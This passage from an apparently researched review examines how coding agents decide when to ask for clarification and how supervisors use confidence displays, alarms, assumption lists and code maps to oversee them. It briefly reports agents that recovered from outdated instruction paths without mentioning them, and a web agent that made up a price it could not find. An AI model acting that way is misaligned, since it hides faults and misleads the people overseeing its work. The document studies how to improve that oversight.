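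Asking before looking at anything doesn't work either. In HiL-Bench's database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 asked about 61% of the gaps when it could explore the database, but only 11% when it had just the task description. A sensible compromise is to read the relevant code first, then ask questions before editing.

### How often Claude Code asks

The best data on everyday use come from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which covers hundreds of thousands of Claude Code sessions from late 2025 and early 2026. Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex goals as on the simplest. According to the software company Cosmic JS's account of the study, Claude asked a question in 16.4% of turns on the most complex goals, and users interrupted in 7.1%.

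New users interrupted the agent in 5% of turns and experienced users in about 9%. Experienced users let the agent work without approving each action in over 40% of sessions, compared with about 20% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving every step to stepping in when something goes wrong. The higher interruption rate counts against the idea that experienced users stop paying attention, although they may also be attempting harder tasks.

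These were the most common reasons for stopping:

| Why Claude stopped | Share | Why users interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice of approaches | 35% | To correct Claude or tell it something it didn't know | 32% |
| To collect test results or other diagnostics | 21% | Claude had hung, was slow or did too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
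| To get passwords or access | 12% | They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% |
| To get approval for an action | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

Nearly a third of the interruptions supplied something the agent lacked or corrected something it got wrong, so perhaps it should have asked in those cases. The data can't show whether it should have, because nobody checked whether Claude stopped at the right moments. Claude itself classified the reasons, and some of its questions may have been unnecessary. The default settings at the time also required users to approve each action, but recent versions don't, so current rates could differ.

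### Cheaper options than stopping

An agent in doubt can often do something less disruptive than stop and wait:

| Option | What it can settle | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Read the file again | Whether a remembered fact is still true | The fact isn't in the file |
| Test the assumption | How the code or environment behaves | The test contains the same misunderstanding |
| Search old tests and issues | What someone decided earlier | Nobody wrote it down, or the record is outdated |
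| Ask, but keep working | What the user wants | The remaining work depends on the answer |
| Mark the change for review | Nothing until the user looks | The change is irreversible, or other work builds on it |

Reading and testing take so little time that an agent should do them even when it has no doubts. If printing the current directory takes five seconds and could save an hour, it is worth doing whenever the chance of being in the wrong directory is above about 0.14%. The agent that built a website in the wrong directory had no doubts, so a rule to check when uncertain would not have helped, but a harness that printed the directory before the first edit would have. Rereading the configuration file would have shown the shop agent the new threshold for free shipping.

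Searching for an answer becomes less promising with each failure. Wang and colleagues give a formula for this. If the answer is somewhere in the records with probability $p$, and each search finds an existing answer with probability $\alpha$, then after $k$ failed searches the next one succeeds with probability

$$q(k) = \frac{p\,\alpha\,(1-\alpha)^k}{1-p+p\,(1-\alpha)^k}$$

With $p$ of 0.5 and $\alpha$ of 0.6, the first search has a 30% chance of success. If it fails, the second has a 17% chance, and if that fails too, the third has an 8% chance. At some point, asking the user becomes more efficient than searching again.

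After asking a question, an agent can work on parts of the task that don't depend on the answer. It can also keep searching for the answer and withdraw the question if it finds one before the user replies. Wang and colleagues show that having other work to do can be a reason to ask sooner, because the user can then reply while the agent is busy. When several agents share one person, the best question to answer next depends on all the questions waiting, so the agents can't work out the order separately. In 864 simulated cases, a policy that considered all the waiting questions cost 18% to 31% less on average than three standard rules. The model assumes that successful searches always return the right answer, but an agent that searches an outdated instruction file may find a wrong one.

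An agent should mark a change for review, rather than stop and ask, when the choice is small and easy to reverse. Suppose an agent has a 20% chance of picking the wrong date format. Answering a question about it would take the user five minutes. Reading a note about it at the end takes one minute, and fixing a wrong choice takes another ten, so marking the change takes the user an average of $1 + 0.2 \times 10 = 3$ minutes. If other code has come to depend on the format and fixing it takes an hour, the average rises to 13 minutes, and the agent should have asked.

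Most actions seem to be reversible. Anthropic estimates that only 0.8% of the tool calls made through its public API are irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Permanently deleting a user's email would also be irreversible. An agent in any doubt about the user's wishes should ask and wait for an answer before taking such an action.

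## How supervisors respond to displayed uncertainty

An agent that doesn't stop to ask can still report problems as it works. Engineers faced the same design question with aircraft automation. In *The "Problem" of Automation*, Norman (1989) argued that automation gives its operators too little feedback, and that this is the real fault behind accidents people blame on too much automation.

### The silent autopilot

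In 1985, the outer right engine of a China Airlines 747 slowly lost power. The plane would have turned right, but the autopilot compensated until it reached its limit. By then the crew had no time to work out the cause. The plane rolled and dived 31,500 feet before they regained control.

Norman asks what would have happened if the captain had handed control to the first officer instead. The captain would have been no more involved in the flying, but the first officer would probably have said something like "I seem to be correcting this thing more and more". Such a comment can help even if the speaker doesn't understand the problem. On another flight, a second officer noticed that the level in one fuel tank was falling although the engines were drawing from a different one. He didn't know why, but he told the captain, who sent him to look at the wing. Meanwhile the captain saw that the control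 wheel had turned to one side because the autopilot had been quietly balancing the plane against a large fuel leak.

In both cases the crew could have seen the problem earlier, because an autopilot moves the same wheel the pilots use. When Norman took part in an informal re-enactment of the fuel leak in a NASA simulator, the second officer again missed the turned wheel, even though he had read the accident report. The full log of an agent's run is a bit like that wheel, because it contains the evidence but nothing draws the supervisor's attention to it.

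Human crews don't always communicate well either. Norman describes a 1979 crash in which the first officer said the plane was too low and the captain didn't reply. The captain was incapacitated and possibly dead, but he so rarely answered that his silence seemed normal. In an earlier United Airlines simulator study, captains pretended to become incapacitated during an approach, and a quarter of the planes hit the ground. Norman takes this as evidence that poor communication is the problem, with or without automation.

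Coding agents, like the autopilot, often compensate for a fault without reporting it. Agents that followed an outdated path in an instruction file nearly always recovered, but they seldom mentioned the path in their final messages, so their recovery hid the fault from the person who could have corrected the file.

Norman thought that a machine would need to understand the system it controlled before it could comment like a first officer. A programmer could write a rule to report one known symptom, but the next fault would have a different one. Language models have removed much of this obstacle because they can describe an unfamiliar discrepancy, but they still have to detect and report it. A harness could help without such understanding, for example by reporting that the agent has worked around four failed commands since its last message. But too many such reports would be a nuisance. Norman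 compared systems that comment on everything to back-seat drivers, and admitted that nobody yet knew how much a system should comment.

### Confidence displays in the cockpit

Knowing how reliable a system is overall doesn't tell pilots whether to trust it in a particular case. McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, tested a display for a neural network that helped pilots detect and handle ice on an aircraft. The display showed the system's current confidence in its own performance and how that confidence had changed over time. Slides published by the NDIA, a U.S. defense industry association, report that pilots' trust was better calibrated with this display than with information about overall reliability alone.

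A similar display for a coding agent would need a confidence estimate that helps distinguish runs that will succeed from runs that will fail. With the estimates made during Claude Opus 4.5's runs, a supervisor would have seen a worrying decline in both cases.

Pilots can also do worse with a display than without one. In another icing experiment, Sarter and colleagues compared status displays, which describe the situation, with command displays, which tell the pilot what to do. Both helped when they were accurate, but pilots performed below their baseline when the information was wrong. The drop was largest with command displays and in unfamiliar icing conditions. The researchers therefore recommend status displays for high-risk work unless the system is perfectly reliable.

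A coding agent can give its supervisor a status message, such as "I last read the configuration file 56 steps ago", or a command, such as "approve this change". The supervisor can check the status message against the log, but to evaluate the command they have to review the change themselves.

### False alarms, misses and graded alarms

Many warnings are simple alarms, and people adapt to an alarm's errors. Human-factors researchers distinguish compliance, acting when the alarm sounds, from reliance, leaving the system alone while the alarm is silent. False alarms tend to reduce compliance, so people respond more slowly or not at all. Misses tend to reduce reliance, so people watch the raw data more closely. For a supervisor of coding agents, that would mean reading the code changes and test output even when the monitor has found no problem.

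Watching the raw data makes sense when a monitor misses a lot, but it takes up the time the monitor was supposed to save. Researchers disagree about how separate the effects of misses and false alarms are. Someone who has seen dozens of false alarms may decide the monitor is no good at all and stop trusting it even when it raises no alarm.

A monitor's missed faults may change a supervisor's behavior less in coding than in a cockpit. A supervisor can usually recognize a false alarm by looking at the run, but a missed fault can stay hidden until a customer reports a bug weeks later. Supervisors might therefore learn to distrust the monitor's alarms long before they learn that it misses faults. They would then respond slowly to alarms and still not check the agent's work between them.

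Norman blamed part of the trouble with alarms on their design. Each instrument had a single threshold and sounded a buzzer when its reading crossed it. One alternative is the likelihood alarm, the subject of a 1988 paper by Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz that Norman cites. It has several levels, which depend on how probable a problem is. Suppose a monitor with one threshold raises 200 alarms, of which 120 are right. Splitting them into two levels might give these invented numbers:

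| Alarm | Right | False | Share that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One level | 120 | 80 | 60% |
| Urgent | 90 | 10 | 90% |
| Cautious | 30 | 70 | 30% |

The supervisor can interrupt their own work for the 100 urgent alarms and look at the others during a break. The monitor catches the same failures as before, but the supervisor now knows which alarms are most likely to be real. This works only if the monitor can rank runs by risk, but early in a run, existing monitors mostly just identify hard tasks.

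### What people think a model knows

People have to judge a language model's reliability mostly from its text, and they aren't good at it. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) reports experiments with 301 people and three models (GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o). Participants read a model's answer and explanation and estimated the chance that the answer was right. The researchers compared these estimates with the models' internal confidence, calculated from token probabilities.

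The models' internal confidence separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.78, while the participants' estimates reached only 0.59 to 0.60. Participants generally overestimated the models' accuracy. Longer explanations made them more confident but no better at spotting wrong answers. An agent's long closing message might reassure a supervisor in the same way.

The researchers then had the models begin their explanations by saying that they were "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure", regardless of their internal confidence. People's estimates followed the wording. To test the effect of honest wording, the researchers kept only the estimates where the wording matched the model's internal confidence. In that subset, people were better calibrated and better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

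However, people's own answers didn't improve. They could tell that an answer was doubtful but didn't know enough to replace it with a better one. A supervisor who has lost track of the codebase would be in a similar position after reading "I'm not sure this fix is right".

An honest hedge is also only as informative as the confidence it reports. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) puts the AUROC of models' confidence at 0.70 to 0.85 on realistic factual questions. In one of its examples, cutting a model's error rate from 25% to 5% by withholding doubtful answers would mean discarding over half of its correct ones. Coding agents' confidence in their own work is often even less informative, so an agent that hedged whenever it was unsure would cast doubt on a lot of good code.

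### Numbers, labels and highlights

The largest experiment on these displays found little effect. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) showed each of 5,151 American adults a screenshot of one chatbot answer about a houseplant, a physics problem or the dose of a blood pressure drug. The answer was either right or wrong, and it came with a high or low confidence label, a percentage (85% or 30%), a more prominent speech bubble, source icons, source icons with a verbal hedge, or nothing.

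Participants rated the accuracy of high-confidence answers at 3.77 on a scale from 1 to 5, and the accuracy of low-confidence answers at 3.62. Labels produced slightly more trust than percentages. Once participants learned whether the answer was right, the type of display no longer affected their trust.

A supervisor who oversees hundreds of runs can learn whether the display is reliable, and so might respond to it more strongly than the participants, who each saw only one answer. The experiment also measured participants' opinions, not whether they checked the answer or found a mistake.

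Interviews with eight chatbot users suggest that the effect is also weak because people disagree about what confidence means. Some took a percentage as the chance that the answer was right, others as the share of the answer that was accurate or that came from the cited source. One person thought high confidence meant that the system had already double-checked the answer, so they wouldn't need to. A programmer could likewise read "80% confident" to mean that 80% of the work is done or that 80% of the tests pass. A message such as "people accepted 80% of past changes with this score" would be harder to misread.

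The same researchers surveyed 1,000 AI users and found that people most often checked answers by looking for more information online. Asking the chatbot for its confidence was one of the least common methods. People seem to prefer evidence they can inspect themselves.

Warren and colleagues also describe an earlier study in which phrases such as "I'm not sure, but..." changed how much people relied on a model, though the effect depended heavily on the exact wording. In another study they review, highlighting the uncertain parts of an answer made people less likely to accept wrong answers but also more likely to reject right ones, which resembles the effect of false alarms.

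Highlighting worked better in a study of programmers, who preferred having the software mark the code they were likely to edit and finished tasks faster when it did. This choice of what to highlight probably matters, because a model may assign a low probability to a variable's name when any name would do, and a high probability to a line that is wrong.

### Displays for people who supervise agents

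User studies with agents are much smaller, and their results conflict on whether better displays help people find mistakes. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of 12 people each, using an agent that browses the web. In the first study, the agent had to work out how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes. In six runs, it couldn't find the child's price and made one up. Only three of the six participants noticed, and none of them got the right answer.

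The researchers then tried three ways of summarizing a finished run. Participants recognized 39% of wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a short text linked to screenshots, and 65% with a list of requirements and assumptions. The tasks differed between designs, so these percentages are only roughly comparable. Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process had looked reasonable. The flowchart may have encouraged this because it showed sensible steps but not how well the agent had carried them out.

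The last study compared the agent's ordinary log with a version that added the list and linked each item to evidence. Each participant judged four finished tasks with each display. Half of the agent's answers were wrong. The counts of wrong judgements below follow from the published averages:

| Result | Ordinary log | Log with the list |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 73% | 77% |
| Wrong answers accepted | 11 of 24 | 11 of 24 |
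| Right answers rejected | 2 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Average time when recognizing a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The list didn't help participants catch more wrong answers. Accuracy rose slightly, but only because they rejected fewer right ones. They were also more confident in their mistakes, and the study was so small that the time saved could be due to chance.

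The way the researchers made the list probably contributed to this false confidence. They wrote it by hand from the agent's account, so the display showed a green check mark for any requirement the agent wrongly believed it had met. An agent that has lost understanding of its task would produce the same misleading check marks. For the list to be a useful warning, each check mark would have to depend on something outside the agent's account, such as a test result or a fresh reading of a file.

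A list seems to work better when it records the programmer's decisions. In *Decision-Oriented Programming with Aporia* (Kasibatla, Pierce and colleagues, 2026), 14 programmers added features to a conference website, once with Claude Code and once with a prototype called Aporia. Before writing any code, Aporia asks yes-or-no questions, such as whether to hide reviewers' identities from authors. It keeps the answers in a list the programmer can edit, and it writes tests for each decision.

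After 25 minutes, participants described what their software did without looking at it, and the researchers compared these descriptions with the code. With Aporia, 4.7% of the described rules contradicted the code, compared with 12.1% with Claude Code. One programmer wrote that unrelated users could see nothing, but the code let them open the papers. Participants made about three times as many decisions with Aporia but didn't report a significantly higher workload. The study can't show whether the questions, the list or the tests caused the difference, though participants rated the list as much more useful than the tests.

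Visual displays of an agent's work may also help. *From Watching to Steering* (2026) compares VibeTrace, a visual display of coding sessions, with the ordinary logs of the agent OpenCode. Twenty people who had used coding agents answered set questions about ten recorded sessions. They understood the sessions and located errors more effectively and efficiently with VibeTrace. However, answering set questions about a recording is easier than noticing an unexpected problem while doing something else.

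*Rasoi* (Sahni, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied more realistic work. For a week, 12 developers used their own coding agents on their own projects, along with a tool that draws a map of the codebase after an edit and marks which parts are new, changed or gone. One developer had asked for an Android app to be made more robust. The map showed that something had been removed, which turned out to be a sound that warned users. Another had asked the agent to split a web app into modules, but the map showed no new modules, so the developer suspected a problem before running the code, which was broken.

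Ten of the 12 developers said that the maps made them more confident in their own understanding, while only two said that they trusted the agent more. Greater confidence in their own understanding is a better result than greater trust in the agent, but it doesn't prove that they understood more. The study had no comparison group, and nobody counted the unwanted changes that developers missed. In the web-agent study, confidence rose without any improvement in catching wrong answers.

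Eight of the developers found the maps most useful at specific moments, such as after a large change, rather than all the time. The NDIA slides similarly advise showing cues about a system's reliability only when people's trust needs correcting. A harness could show a map after the agent finishes a large edit rather than during it.

A short display also needs a way to select what it shows. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, tested whether language models can pick out the decisions a user should check. In part of the test, they cut off real coding sessions just before the user objected to one of the agent's decisions, and asked eight models to identify that decision. The best score was 0.52 out of 1. Organizing the log into a graph of related actions and evidence raised most models' scores, for example from 0.38 to 0.48 for Claude Sonnet 5. Even so, an automatic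 list would probably omit many decisions that users care about.

### One warning in five forms

Consider the shop agent again. At step 4 it reads in a configuration file that orders over 100 get free shipping. Someone then lowers the threshold to 50. At step 60, the agent rewrites the checkout page and, instead of having the page read the threshold from the file, types the number 100 into the code. A warning about this could take any of five forms:

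| Form | What the supervisor sees | Tests with users |
|---|---|---|
| Number | "90% confident that the checkout page is correct" | Pilots (McGuirl and Sarter) and chatbot users (Warren and colleagues) |
| Verbal hedge | "I'm fairly sure the checkout page is correct" | People judging a model's answers (Steyvers and colleagues, Warren and colleagues) |
| List of unverified assumptions | "The free-shipping threshold is still 100 (last read at step 4)" | Users of a web agent (Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues); a list of decisions with programmers (Kasibatla and colleagues) |
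| Marked code | The line `if total >= 100:` is highlighted | Programmers, with highlights that predicted edits (in work cited by Warren and colleagues) |
| Change in the agent's map | "The checkout page no longer depends on the configuration file" | No direct test; maps of the code itself with developers (Sahni and colleagues) |

The number and the hedge would probably not help here. The agent has no reason to doubt the threshold, so both would reassure the supervisor, and neither would point to the shipping rule.

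The list gives the supervisor something to check, and opening the configuration file would take seconds. The list also doesn't depend on the agent having doubts. The harness already records when the agent reads each file, so it could add "last read at step 4" itself. But the list would be long, because an agent relies on hundreds of facts it hasn't checked recently. The harness could shorten it by including only facts that the latest edit depends on, or files that have changed since the agent read them.

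Highlighting the line shows the supervisor where the mistake is, but doesn't explain what is wrong. A programmer who didn't know about the new threshold could look at the highlighted 100 and see nothing unusual. A short note from the list, placed beside the line, would solve this.

The change in the map shows that the page has stopped using the configuration file, which is a design mistake whatever the threshold is. It wouldn't reveal the outdated threshold itself, because the map would have stayed the same if the agent had only repeated that number in an answer to a customer. Agents also sometimes drop correct links from their maps for no apparent reason, so warnings based on map changes would produce false alarms unless the harness checked each change against the code.

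On this reasoning, a short list linked to the marked lines looks like the best choice for outdated facts. But none of these studies compares all five forms, and the web-agent study is a reason to be cautious about lists. Researchers could test this by planting the same false belief in an agent's run and showing each programmer one of the five forms of warning or none. They would count how many programmers notice it, and include runs without one to measure how often each form leads programmers to reject good work.
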